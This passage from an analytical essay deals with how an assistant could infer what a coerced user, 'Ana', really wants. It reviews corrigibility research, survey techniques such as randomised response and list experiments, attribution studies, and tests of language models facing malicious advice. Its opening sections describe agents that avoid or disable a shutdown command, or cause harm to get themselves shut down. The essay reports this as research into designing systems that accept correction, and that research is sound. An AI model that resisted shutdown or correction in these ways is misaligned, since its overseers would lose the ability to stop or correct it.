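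However, an assistant that has to obey "stop" may try to avoid hearing it. When Carey lets the faulty robot take a route on which the shutdown command doesn't work, the robot takes it, and the human's average score is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, an agent may use resources to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, to make them press it. An agent that wanted to be shut down might even do harm so that its alarmed programmers would press the button. Carey tried setting the shutdown reward equal to the reward the robot would expect from continuing after it reached the button. This worked if avoiding the button slightly lowered the robot's total reward, but failed if avoiding it raised the total even slightly.

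*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing the conflict by making deference the AI's only overriding goal. The system would aim to help a designated person, its "principal", guide and correct it, and would accept shutdown unconditionally. If the principal told it to draw cats, it would obey because ignoring even one order would weaken the principal's control. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't report tests of the idea.

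A threat against Ana brings two parts of this goal into conflict. Unconditional obedience would give her relative control, while protecting her control might mean refusing an order he forced her to give. By Harms's proposed measure of power, she has very little when she speaks under a severe threat. But if the assistant may refuse whenever it judges that someone is coercing her, its obedience again depends on its model of pressure. Potham and Harms also want technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. One such limit, a cap on transfers to relatives, would protect Ana without the assistant having to decide whether anyone had threatened her.

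### Goals built to accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to remove an AI's incentive to avoid the button. An "update" is any change to the AI's goal, including shutdown. Whenever the AI acts, it also chooses whether to accept or reject updates, and it can reject them without penalty. It scores each action by how well it would expect to achieve its original goal if it rejected updates, then adds a small bonus for accepting them.

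Suppose the assistant's plan is worth 10 points, disabling Ana's stop button loses it 1 point, and accepting an update adds 0.1. If the assistant leaves the button alone, it scores 10 if it rejects updates and 10.1 if it accepts them. If it disables the button, it scores 9 or 9.1. The assistant therefore leaves the button alone and accepts any update. It considers only the current step's score, so it can't gain by protecting its goal for later.

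Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding updates for its own sake. Until an update arrives, the AI achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the change, provided that the world doesn't react to which goal the AI has. Unlike the result about assistance games, this one doesn't require the AI to be trying to satisfy human preferences.

In one test, agents in a small grid could disable two kinds of shutdown signal, and Hudson wanted them to disable only the "improper" kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only that kind, while all the alternatives almost never did. One alternative was an agent programmed always to accept proper updates, which supports Carey's concern that such an agent may avoid the signal instead. In a second test, which involved picking fruit, simply giving a large reward for updates worked nearly as well as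 the transformation. Hudson acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the method works for large language models.

Hudson's guarantee covers only updates sent through "proper channels", which designers may define as broadly or narrowly as they like. If anything Ana types into the app counts as proper, the assistant will accept an update that her relative forced her to send. If coerced updates don't count, something has to detect the coercion. If the assistant wrongly classified her sincere "stop" as improper, the guarantee would not protect against its incentive to block it. In Hudson's test, the agents were supposed to disable improper signals.

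The designers can reduce this risk by defining the channel without reference to Ana's state of mind. They could let her pause the assistant at any time but require a second person, whom she chose in advance, to confirm any change to its goal. Her relative could still force a pause, but he would have to coerce or deceive two people to make the assistant work for him. However, Ana would have to wait for the second person even when no one was pressuring her and the change she wanted was right.

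## Obtaining statements free of pressure

The assistant could try to obtain statements from Ana that need no discounting, instead of estimating how much to discount the ones it has. The Bayesian in the 2014 thread thought this would avoid the need to define pressure, because describing any one environment free of it would be enough. Whatever Ana says there, or would say there, would count as what she wants.

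Someone has to choose that environment, and the assistant has to find out what Ana would say in it. It could put her there, compare her answers in several settings, or work out her answer without asking her.

### Secret ballots

A threat works only if the person making it can find out whether the victim complied. If Ana's relative punishes every "no" he learns about, and she thinks he will learn about hers with probability *q*, her expected penalty for saying "no" falls from T to *q*T. A secret ballot lowers *q*. At *q* = 10 percent, a threat of T = 6 has the force of one of 0.6, so her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 12 and raises the probability that she wants the transfer from 0.30 to 0.83. At *q* = 0, she answers as if nobody had threatened her.

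This works only if Ana cannot prove how she answered. If she could photograph her ballot, her relative could demand the photograph and treat its absence as a "no".

She also has to believe the ballot is secret. Suppose it is, but she assumes her relative will find out her answer anyway. Her "yes" should leave the assistant's probability at 0.31, but an assistant that trusts the ballot will put it at 0.90. That assistant would have done better to ask her openly and discount her answer.

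The outcome can also reveal Ana's answer, because her relative can check whether the money arrives. An election hides each vote among thousands, but Ana is the only voter here. The assistant could give her an excuse by randomly refusing a share *r* of the transfers she approves. If her relative punishes her whenever the money fails to arrive, saying "yes" is then risky too, and the extra penalty for "no" falls to (1 − *r*)T. To reduce that penalty from 6 to 0.6, the assistant would have to refuse nine out of ten transfers she approves. Secret ballots are therefore much better suited to questions put to many people at once.

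### Randomised response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way to protect people even when others can see their answers. He designed it for survey questions that people evade out of modesty or fear of seeming bigoted. Each person spins a spinner that nobody else can see and answers the question it selects, which is the sensitive question with probability *p* and its opposite otherwise.

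Suppose the assistant asks many people in Ana's position. With probability *p* they answer "Do you want the transfer?", and with probability 1 − *p* they answer "Do you not want the transfer?" If everyone answers truthfully, the share who say "yes" is

P(yes) = *p* × share + (1 − *p*) × (1 − share)

where "share" is the proportion who want the transfer. Solving for it gives

share = (P(yes) + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

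With *p* = 0.7 and 42 percent saying "yes", the share is 0.12 / 0.4, or 30 percent. At *p* = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because "yes" is then equally likely whatever people want.

An individual answer remains ambiguous. Someone who wants the transfer says "yes" 70 percent of the time and someone who doesn't says it 30 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.3. If Ana says "yes", the probability that she wants the transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The assistant could ask her to spin repeatedly until it was sure, but a relative who saw the same answers would become sure too.

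The protection also makes the survey less precise. Warner calculates that if half the population has the trait and *p* is 0.75, the survey needs about 400 people to be as precise as a direct survey of 100 people who all answer truthfully. If 30 percent have the trait and *p* is 0.7, it needs about seven times as many people as the direct survey.

That can still be worthwhile, because a larger sample doesn't correct for lying. In another of Warner's examples, 60 percent of people belong to a majority group, and one in ten of the others falsely claims to. A direct survey of 1,000 people then overestimates the majority by 4 percentage points on average. Randomised response cuts the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, by 79 percent with *p* = 0.9 and by 15 percent with *p* = 0.7. With *p* = 0.6, the error is more than three times that of the direct survey.

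Warner's comparison assumes that the spinner makes everyone truthful, though he recognised that whether it does is an empirical question. A relative who punishes the word "no" will punish it whatever the spinner showed, so Ana has the same reason as before to say "yes". Even a few people who ignore the spinner can badly distort the estimate. If 10 percent always say "yes", the share who say it rises from 42 to 48 percent, and the formula then gives an estimate of 44 percent instead of 30. In a direct survey where everyone else told the truth, the same 10 percent would raise the estimate only to 37 percent.

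Another version of the method forces some people to give the sensitive answer. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German reference centre for bioethics, describes a survey about doping in which people whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer "yes" whether or not they had doped. The researchers knew how common such birthdays were, so they could estimate how many people had doped without knowing whether any particular "yes" was a confession. For people like Ana the dangerous answer is "no", so the survey would have to make some of them say "no". This would help if their relatives accepted the instruction as an excuse.

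If people follow the instructions, randomised response can show why 70 percent of the group now say "yes" openly. With *p* = 0.7, 59 percent would say "yes" in the randomised survey if preferences had changed, but only 42 percent if threats had spread. Surveying about a hundred people would usually be enough to distinguish these explanations. The assistant still could not learn from the survey whether Ana herself wants the transfer.

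### List experiments

A list experiment hides a sensitive answer inside a count. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show both the same list, with one sensitive item added for one group. People report how many items apply to them but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method to check whether Russians were lying to pollsters about supporting their president. One list named three other politicians, and a longer version added Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, people who saw the short list said they supported 1.11 of the politicians on average, and those who saw the long one said 1.92. The difference implies that 81 percent supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did,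 which was not a statistically significant difference. Across all the lists used that year, estimated support was about 80 percent, so most of it seemed genuine.

The method doesn't protect someone who supports nobody on the long list, because answering "none" reveals that they don't support Putin. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues considered this problem in an earlier memo, *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2015). About a third of the people who saw the long lists in January said they supported exactly one politician. If all of them supported nobody and were afraid to admit it, Putin's support would fall to between 44 and 47 percent. They considered this an implausible worst case, since many people presumably did support one politician.

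The researchers also tested the method on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear rejecting. The list estimate of his support was 9 points below the direct one, so the method probably produced the small gap for Putin as well. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, which researchers call artificial deflation.

This problem became much larger when Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The table compares some of the results, including those for Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested.

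| Politician and survey | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

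If the gaps in the later surveys measured false support, about a fifth of Russians would have been pretending to support Putin, and almost as many would have been pretending to support Castro. The gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro when everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", replaced the other politicians on the list.

Frye and colleagues therefore think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they don't consider the question settled. If fear explained the gaps, Russians would have to have been afraid to reject Castro but quite willing to admit supporting Navalny. The undercount may also differ from one politician to the next, in which case the lists couldn't measure how popular any of them was. The researchers recommend that every such study include a comparison like the one with Castro.

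That comparison requires someone to decide beforehand that opinions about Castro are free of pressure. Deciding this is much easier than defining pressure, but if the decision were wrong, subtracting the gap for Castro from the gap for Putin would hide real fear.

List experiments also can't detect manipulation. The 2015 memo points out that biased media coverage may have shaped what Russians thought of Putin. A person who believes false reports about him will sincerely include him in their count, just as Ana would sincerely ask for the transfer after hearing the story about the bank.

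### Comparing levels of pressure

If no setting is completely free of pressure, the assistant could compare settings with more and less of it. It would learn little from comparing yes-or-no answers, though, because a difference between what Ana says at home and at work doesn't show where she is under less pressure.

It can learn more if Ana has more than two options. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) studies people who feel they must be able to justify their choices to others or themselves. They have a true preference, but they choose only among options that a good and reasonable person might rank best. One example is a 1979 experiment in which people chose between two rooms showing films, one of which had a stranger in a wheelchair sitting in it. When the films were different, people usually chose the room without the stranger, because they could say they preferred the film there.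 When both rooms showed the same film, they usually joined the stranger.

Suppose Ana's relative is listening, and she feels unable to justify keeping her savings in her current account when she could give them to him. But she can justify locking them in a fixed-term deposit, because it pays more interest.

| Options the assistant offers | Ana's choice |
|---|---|
| Keep the savings where they are, or lock them up | Keep |
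| Keep, or give them to her relative | Give |
| Lock, or give | Lock |
| Keep, lock, or give | Lock |

No single ranking can produce these choices, since "keep" beats "lock", "lock" beats "give" and "give" beats "keep". In Ridout's model, though, they reveal exactly one true order of preference. If Ana likes an option better than the one she picks, she must have been unable to justify it, and including it in a larger list would not change her choice. But adding "give" to the first pair switches her choice from "keep" to "lock", so when she picks "lock" over "give", she must like "lock" better. Adding "lock" to "give" and "keep" also changes her choice, so by the same argument she likes "keep" better than "lock". She would most like to keep her savings and least like to give them away, even though she gave them away when her only alternative was to keep them.

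The assistant recovers one person's preference entirely from choices she made under pressure. Ridout then adds a second setting with more pressure, in which fewer choices are justifiable. For instance, Ana might give her savings away whenever "give" is on the list. A single true preference can explain her choices in both settings if two conditions hold. First, the choices under low pressure must fit the model by themselves. Second, her choices under high pressure must not depend on whether the list includes an option that was already unjustifiable under low pressure or that she gave up when the pressure rose.

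The model can sometimes show that someone has put the settings in the wrong order. Suppose the assistant mistakenly thinks that Ana is freer in the setting where she always gives. The table shows that she would rather lock up her savings than give them away. If she really were freer where she always gives, she could justify at least as much there as in the other setting, so she would have locked up her savings there too.

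If Ana's choices under low pressure fit a single ranking, Ridout shows that an analyst can take that ranking as her true preference. If any version of the model fits her choices under high pressure, one with this ranking will. But this doesn't mean the low-pressure setting is free of pressure. If Ana always gives her savings away in both settings, the model fits perfectly with a true preference for giving, even if pressure caused her to give in both.

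The conclusions also depend on Ana wanting the same things in both settings, which rules out grooming in between. She must not make mistakes or worry about being consistent from one choice to the next, and the pressure must work by taking away her excuses. A severe threat wouldn't do that, because her relative wouldn't care how much interest the deposit paid.

More seriously, the model treats conscience as pressure. Ridout also applies it to a hiring experiment in which people tended to choose a man over a woman for a traditionally male job, and justified the choice by education or experience, whichever favoured him. The model infers that they truly prefer to hire men. Many of them might sincerely reject that preference, and an assistant that acted on it would be serving their prejudice. Similarly, if Ana is more generous when her family is watching, she may be giving in to them, or their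 presence may remind her of something she values. Calling the private choice the true one is a normative assumption.

### Earlier statements

The assistant could also look for something Ana said before the pressure began. If she freely told it last year that she would never make such a transfer, her relative can't change that statement now. The assistant only needs to know when his influence started and that she hasn't changed her mind for other reasons.

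Statements become weaker evidence of what a person wants as they age. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that Ana reconsiders the transfer from scratch, and that each time she does, there is a 30 percent chance that she wants it. Right after she says "no" without pressure, the probability that she wants the transfer is 2 percent. It rises to 5 percent after a year and 20 percent after ten years. Relying on a statement regardless of its age would also bring back the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

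People rarely state their views on a question before it comes up, so Ana may never have said anything about the transfer. The assistant would then have to work out what she would have said.

### What the person would have said

Several proposals for aligning very powerful AI systems use answers that nobody gave. In the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, a person receives a large file of random data and spends a day writing a reply before the AI starts. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have written if the file had contained a question instead, such as what goal the AI should have. The day is already over, so the AI can't threaten or mislead the person. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

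The AI has to calculate the missing reply. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a function for this that splits a description of the world into the file and everything else, then replaces the file with a different one. According to the sketch, the function will produce garbage in the great majority of cases, and the method relies on the hope that it will work often enough for the right answers to stand out. Replacing the file is a hard intervention, like Ana's relative typing "yes" on her phone. The AI then has to predict how the new question would have affected the person's reply, so it needs a causal model of that person.

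Ana's assistant would need one too. Suppose she says "yes" under a threat of T = 6, and the assistant wants to know what she would have said without it. It first uses her actual answer to update its estimate of her preference, which rises from 0.30 to 0.31. It then sets the threat to zero, leaves her preference alone, and predicts her answer:

0.31 × 0.953 + 0.69 × 0.047 = 0.33

So the chance that she would have said "yes" is 33 percent. If the assistant didn't know about the threat, it would have started this calculation from 0.90 instead of 0.31 and arrived at 86 percent. The calculation uses the same graph and probabilities as ordinary discounting, so it fails whenever discounting fails. For example, if the assistant can't tell whether her relative threatened her or changed what she wants, it can't tell whether removing his influence would change only her answer or her preference as well.

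The assistant could instead use answers that she and people like her gave freely in the past to predict what she would say without pressure, but someone would first have to identify which answers were given freely.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) precisely defined a goal for an AI, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling one. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay on a personal blog, the proposal is to make a mathematical model of a human brain, then specify an environment in which the modelled person spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever that person finally decides on.

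This comes close to what the Bayesian had in mind, because the designers describe one environment without defining pressure. The essay's objection is that every detail of the description contains a hidden value judgement. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so perhaps the modelled person should never be hungry. But being able to feel hunger may also be part of why people care about others who suffer. The designers would have to decide whether hunger distorts moral judgement or informs it, which is much like deciding whether an influence on Ana is pressure or a reason.

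Such an environment, like Ana's private room, doesn't remove a false belief caused by an earlier lie, and centuries of thinking might not correct that belief without new evidence. The designers could model Ana's brain as it was before she heard the story about the bank, but only if they knew about the story and when she heard it.

### Whether one environment is enough

The Bayesian was right that the assistant doesn't need a general definition of pressure. Most people would agree that Ana is freer in a private room than in front of a relative who has threatened her, even if they disagree about what coercion is. But someone still has to make such judgements, and each method requires a different one.

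| Method | Whose preference it recovers | What someone must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | One person's, if the result doesn't reveal the vote | The voter believes that the ballot is secret |
| Randomised response | A group's | People follow the instructions |
| List experiment | A group's | Nobody is afraid to be honest about the comparison item |
| Comparing settings | One person's | Pressure only takes away excuses, and wants stay the same |
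| Earlier statement | One person's | The influence hadn't begun, and wants stay the same |
| Hypothetical answer | One person's | The causal model is right, and the imagined setting is free |

Knowing a group's preferences is often enough to set a general policy. If 30 percent of people in Ana's position want such a transfer and most of the others are under threat, the developers could add a waiting period for everyone. But when the assistant has to decide Ana's own case, the 30 percent figure is only a starting point.

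Privacy also works only against pressure that depends on what she says. In the version of the story in which Ana's relative has been paying her rent and will stop unless he gets the money, she may sincerely ask for the transfer even in the private room, because her rent still depends on it. The designers could tell the assistant to imagine a room in which her rent is safe, but they would then have to decide which other facts about her life to change, such as her relative's debts or her fear of losing him. The room should leave out any that count as pressure and keep any that are reasons she should take into account, so the designers have to tell the two apart before they can describe the room.

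## How well people and language models discount

When the assistant can't ask Ana in private, it has to decide how much to discount her answer. It will probably learn this from people's judgements or use a language model trained on people's writing. Either source can be wrong about how strongly threats affect people, or right about that but still wrong about what to conclude from Ana's "yes".

### Essays written to order

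The best-known experiment on discounting is in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). Jones and Harris gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. The exam question had told the writer to defend Castro or to criticise him, or had left the choice open. The readers then predicted how the writer would really respond to ten statements about Cuba, and their predictions were added up to give a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

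| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The gap between the attitudes that readers attributed to writers on opposing sides was half as large when readers knew the writers had no choice of side. If the writers had no freedom at all in what they wrote, the essays would carry no information about their attitudes, and the gap should have been zero.

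The ten readers whose estimates averaged 44.1 disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other groups. Some apparently took the essay at face value while others ignored it almost completely, so the average doesn't mean that a typical person applies half the proper discount.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed the instructions or doubted that a teacher would set such a question. In a second experiment, with 97 students, they presented the essays as opening speeches for a college debate, where people often argue for sides they reject. They also had some participants write an assigned speech before judging someone else's. Across three experiments, readers still tended to believe that writers held the attitude they had been told to express. Jones and Harris concluded that people allow for pressure, but perhaps less than a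 rational analysis would require.

When writers had to defend a position but produced a balanced essay instead, readers inferred that they opposed the position. This resembles the earlier result that a refusal made under threat can be stronger evidence than a refusal made without one.

### When the pressure may be weak

Psychologists call the readers' tendency the correspondence bias. But the readers reasoned badly only if they believed the exam question left the writer no freedom. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, separates two questions that the word "bias" combines: whether people's estimates are accurate, and whether those estimates follow from their own beliefs about the situation.

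To study the second question, Jennings models a writer with attitude *a* who has to argue for position *p*. The strength of the pressure, *s*, runs from 0 to 1. On average, the essay takes the position

*a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*

with some random variation. A writer under no pressure expresses their own view, one under complete pressure expresses *p*, and anyone in between compromises.

Suppose the essay takes exactly the position requested. Unless the pressure is complete, the attitude that best explains the essay is still *p*, but stronger pressure makes the essay less precise evidence. The reader should then rely more on what people in general think. If attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and essays vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the essay should be

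4 / (4 + 1 / (1 − *s*)²)

This is 80 percent without pressure, 39 percent at *s* = 0.6 and 4 percent at *s* = 0.9.

Jennings came close to all four averages in the table by assuming that few Americans supported Castro and that *s* was 0 for writers who chose their side and 0.6 for writers who were told which side to take. So the readers may have reasoned correctly from the belief that a student told to defend Castro could still hold back somewhat.

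The model also explains the inference about writers who waver. Suppose the requested position is +2 and the essay scores +1. If *s* is 0.25, the best-fitting attitude is (1 − 0.5) / 0.75, or about +0.7. If *s* is 0.75, it is (1 − 1.5) / 0.25, or −2. Half-hearted compliance is therefore mild evidence of agreement when the pressure is weak, but evidence of opposition when it is strong. An assistant that recorded only whether Ana said "yes" would lose this information. If it knew her relative had threatened her severely, a reluctant "I suppose so" should make it less confident that she wants the transfer.

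A related defence applies when the observer doesn't know how strong the pressure was. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, question whether the famous result shows a bias. *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* argues that the judgements in the classic studies have only been interpreted as biased.

Ana's case shows how uncertainty about pressure can make an assistant seem to discount too little. Suppose the assistant knows that her relative threatened her, but thinks the threat is equally likely to have been mild (T = 1) or severe (T = 6). Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance that Ana says "yes" is 99 percent if she wants the transfer and 54 percent if she doesn't. Her "yes" therefore raises the probability that she wants it from 0.30 to 0.44. Someone who knew that the threat was severe would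 put that probability at 0.31 and might think the assistant gullible, even though it had used its information correctly.

The evidence for this defence of the 1967 readers is limited. Jennings chose the value 0.6 because it fitted the results, and did not measure how much freedom those readers thought the writers had. Jennings did ask about freedom in a new sample of 246 people, who read essays for or against the death penalty and learned that the writers' sides had been assigned at random. Readers who thought the writer had less choice made less extreme estimates, as the model predicts, but the relationship was weak (a partial correlation of −0.16), and it does not show that people discount by the right amount.

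Some of those readers also wrongly thought that the writer had influenced the assignment, and they made more extreme estimates than the rest. Given their mistake, this was reasonable, because if teachers tended to give pro-Castro essays to students who liked Castro, the assignment itself would be evidence of the writer's attitude. In Ana's case, by the same reasoning, the threat is evidence that she didn't want to pay, because relatives have more reason to threaten people who don't.

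People can reason consistently and still reach the wrong answer if they start from a false belief. Jennings cites research in which participants judged essays that other participants had actually written to order. Their estimates of the writers' views were closer to the positions in the essays than to what the writers said they believed. People seem to underestimate how readily others comply, so an assistant that learned from human judges how much pressure a threat exerts would probably take coerced statements too seriously.

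### Coerced confessions

Juries face a similar task with higher stakes. In 1991, the United States Supreme Court ruled that wrongly admitting a coerced confession could be a "harmless error", one that doesn't increase the risk of a mistaken conviction. *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (Kassin and Sukel, 1997) tested that idea in two studies, with a total of 85 psychology students as mock jurors. They read transcripts of a murder trial, which differed in whether the confession was obtained under high or low pressure and whether the judge ruled it admissible.

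Jurors who rated a pressured confession as less voluntary and believed that it hadn't affected their verdict were still more likely to convict than jurors who had read no confession, according to an article in The Jury Expert.

A higher conviction rate doesn't by itself show bad reasoning. If an interrogation gets confessions from 60 percent of guilty suspects and 30 percent of innocent ones, a confession still doubles the odds of guilt. A court may also have reasons to exclude a coerced confession that are unrelated to its value as evidence. It is more worrying that the jurors sincerely reported setting the confession aside when it had influenced them, because this means that asking people whether they have discounted a statement is a poor way to check.

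### What an action reveals about desire

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied what observers infer about desire, which is closer to Ana's case than inferring a past event from a confession or an opinion from the Castro essays. In the six experiments reported in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, 1,554 participants read short stories about two characters and judged why the characters had acted as they did.

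One story involves two people at a food truck who take bites from the same burrito. They may want the food very much, or be close enough not to mind sharing it, or have no knife within reach. In the model that Chen and colleagues test, people weigh the reward from an action against its cost:

cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

"Risk" is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through saliva. Intimacy runs from 0 (completely formal) to 1 (completely intimate), and γ controls how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy increases.

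Participants in the first two experiments knew how close the characters were. They judged how much the pair would like the food before and after finding out whether the pair shared it. Sharing was stronger evidence that the characters wanted the food when their relationship was formal, because they had to want it enough to put up with the awkwardness. Declining to share was stronger evidence that they didn't want it when the relationship was intimate, because awkwardness couldn't explain the refusal.

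If Ana agrees to something despite a downside, her "yes" reveals more about what she wants. A threat has the opposite effect because it makes refusing worse, so she may agree only to avoid the threatened consequence. The participants evidently understood the first point, and they adjusted their inferences to the size of the downside.

Participants also explained away evidence of closeness. When told what the characters wanted and asked how close they were, participants treated biting from the same burrito as weaker evidence if the characters badly wanted the food or would have had to go some distance for a knife. The same pattern appeared in stories about sharing towels, beds and secrets. In each pair of experiments, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with participants' average judgements.

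That correlation doesn't show that people explain away by the right amount, because Chen and colleagues estimated the weights of desire, effort and discomfort from the participants' own answers. If everyone gave discomfort half the weight it deserved, the best-fitting model would too. The test Jennings describes is stricter because it measures people's beliefs about the pressure separately and then checks whether their conclusions follow from those beliefs.

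The stories also involve pairs who act together by mutual understanding. Chen and colleagues note that their model treats each pair as a single decision-maker, which may leave out something important when one of them acts reluctantly or without consent. Ana and her relative would be such a pair.

### A rational model of biased advice

Studies of language models have mostly used a different task, in which someone recommends a product and the model judges how good it is. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with a cognitive science theory of how a rational listener treats a speaker who may have an ulterior motive.

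In this theory, the speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward and their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ measures benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about themselves. The speaker imagines a trusting listener who takes every statement literally, and works out how that listener would act on each thing the speaker could say. The probability of saying *u* is then proportional to

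exp(β × expected joint reward after saying *u*)

where a larger β means that the speaker chooses more reliably. The real listener knows that speakers reason this way and applies Bayes' rule to work back from the recommendation to the reward, averaging over anything uncertain about the speaker's benevolence and incentives.

The simplest case of this theory turns out to be the threat model in another form. Suppose a friend either recommends a savings account to Ana or says nothing, and expects her to follow any recommendation. The account is worth +1 to her if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the friend earns a commission C if she opens it. Then

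P(recommends | good) = s(βλ + β(1 − λ)C)

P(recommends | bad) = s(β(1 − λ)C − βλ)

These are the equations for Ana's answer under threat, with *a* = βλ and T = β(1 − λ)C. The commission pushes the friend towards "yes" just as the threat pushed Ana.

With β = 4 and λ = 0.75, a recommendation without a commission counts 20 to 1 in favour of the account. A commission of 3 reduces this to 2 to 1, and a commission of 6 to 1.05 to 1. If the friend cares less about Ana, with λ = 0.25, even an unpaid recommendation counts only 2.7 to 1, and a commission of 1 reduces it to 1.1 to 1. Low benevolence therefore weakens advice in two ways, because the speaker cares less about whether it is good and more about the money.

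### How older language models compare

Wu and colleagues first checked whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to give them. Two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles a picture contained. The second player, who had the harder picture, then either received the first player's advice or spied on that player's own answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards the spied answer than towards the advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing.

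When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they relied more on both kinds of information. In three of four cases, their answers moved more than 60 percent of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35 percent for people.

The main experiment used recommendations about finance, property and medicine. Each came from one of four people, ranging from a stranger to a romantic partner, who stood to gain one of four amounts from it. The models rated how far they trusted each person, how much each payment would matter to that person, and how good the product was after each recommendation. Wu and colleagues put each model's ratings of trust and payment into the rational theory and checked how well it predicted that model's ratings of the product.

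| Model | Correlation with the rational theory | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
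| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without special training in reasoning did best. The three reasoning models did worse, especially when they were advising a user instead of deciding for themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the theory was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it was helping someone else, as Ana's assistant is.

These figures measure consistency, since the theory used each model's own opinions about the speaker. A model that greatly overestimated strangers' honesty could still score well. The figures also don't measure whether a model discounts enough. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a model that applied half the proper discount to every recommendation could have a correlation of 1. The large models also resembled people more closely than the rational theory did, so they may have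 learned people's mistakes along with their good judgement.

In the last experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read transcripts of 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations between their responses and the rational theory were between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised this to between 0.03 and 0.31, still far below the results for the simple stories. The models' responses generally fitted the theory better for short adverts than for long ones, which suggests that the extra detail distracted them.

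Gullibility may not explain the whole drop. A real advert contains information about the product, and a model that uses this information sensibly will differ in its judgments from a theory that doesn't include it. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility. The incentives also probably varied less in the adverts than in the stories, because someone had paid for every advert, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

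All ten models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems in use in late 2026. In particular, the successors to three early reasoning models may not share their weakness.

### Newer models often notice and don't act

More recent studies still find serious failures. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, on practical tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best deal from listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. They got advice from another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and which the researchers had secretly instructed either to help or to mislead.

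Without advice, the models succeeded about 71 percent of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41 points. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice. With only 24 tasks, the differences between individual models are uncertain, but all six did much worse when given malicious advice.

The researchers then asked the models to rate how useful it would be to follow each piece of advice, from −1 to 1. On average, every model rated the malicious suggestions negatively and the helpful ones positively. The models could evaluate the advice, but they didn't use this ability properly when choosing what to do.

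Robinson and colleagues therefore added a separate program that collects these ratings, uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether the adviser is helpful, and weighs that estimate against the model's own ability at the task. With this program, the model did about as well under malicious advice as it did with no advice, and it kept most of the benefit of good advice. The Bayesian in the 2014 thread would have welcomed the result, because a simple explicit model of the adviser improved on the language model's unaided judgement. But the program could judge the adviser by whether the advice served a known goal. Ana's assistant can't do this, because Ana's goal is what it is trying to learn.

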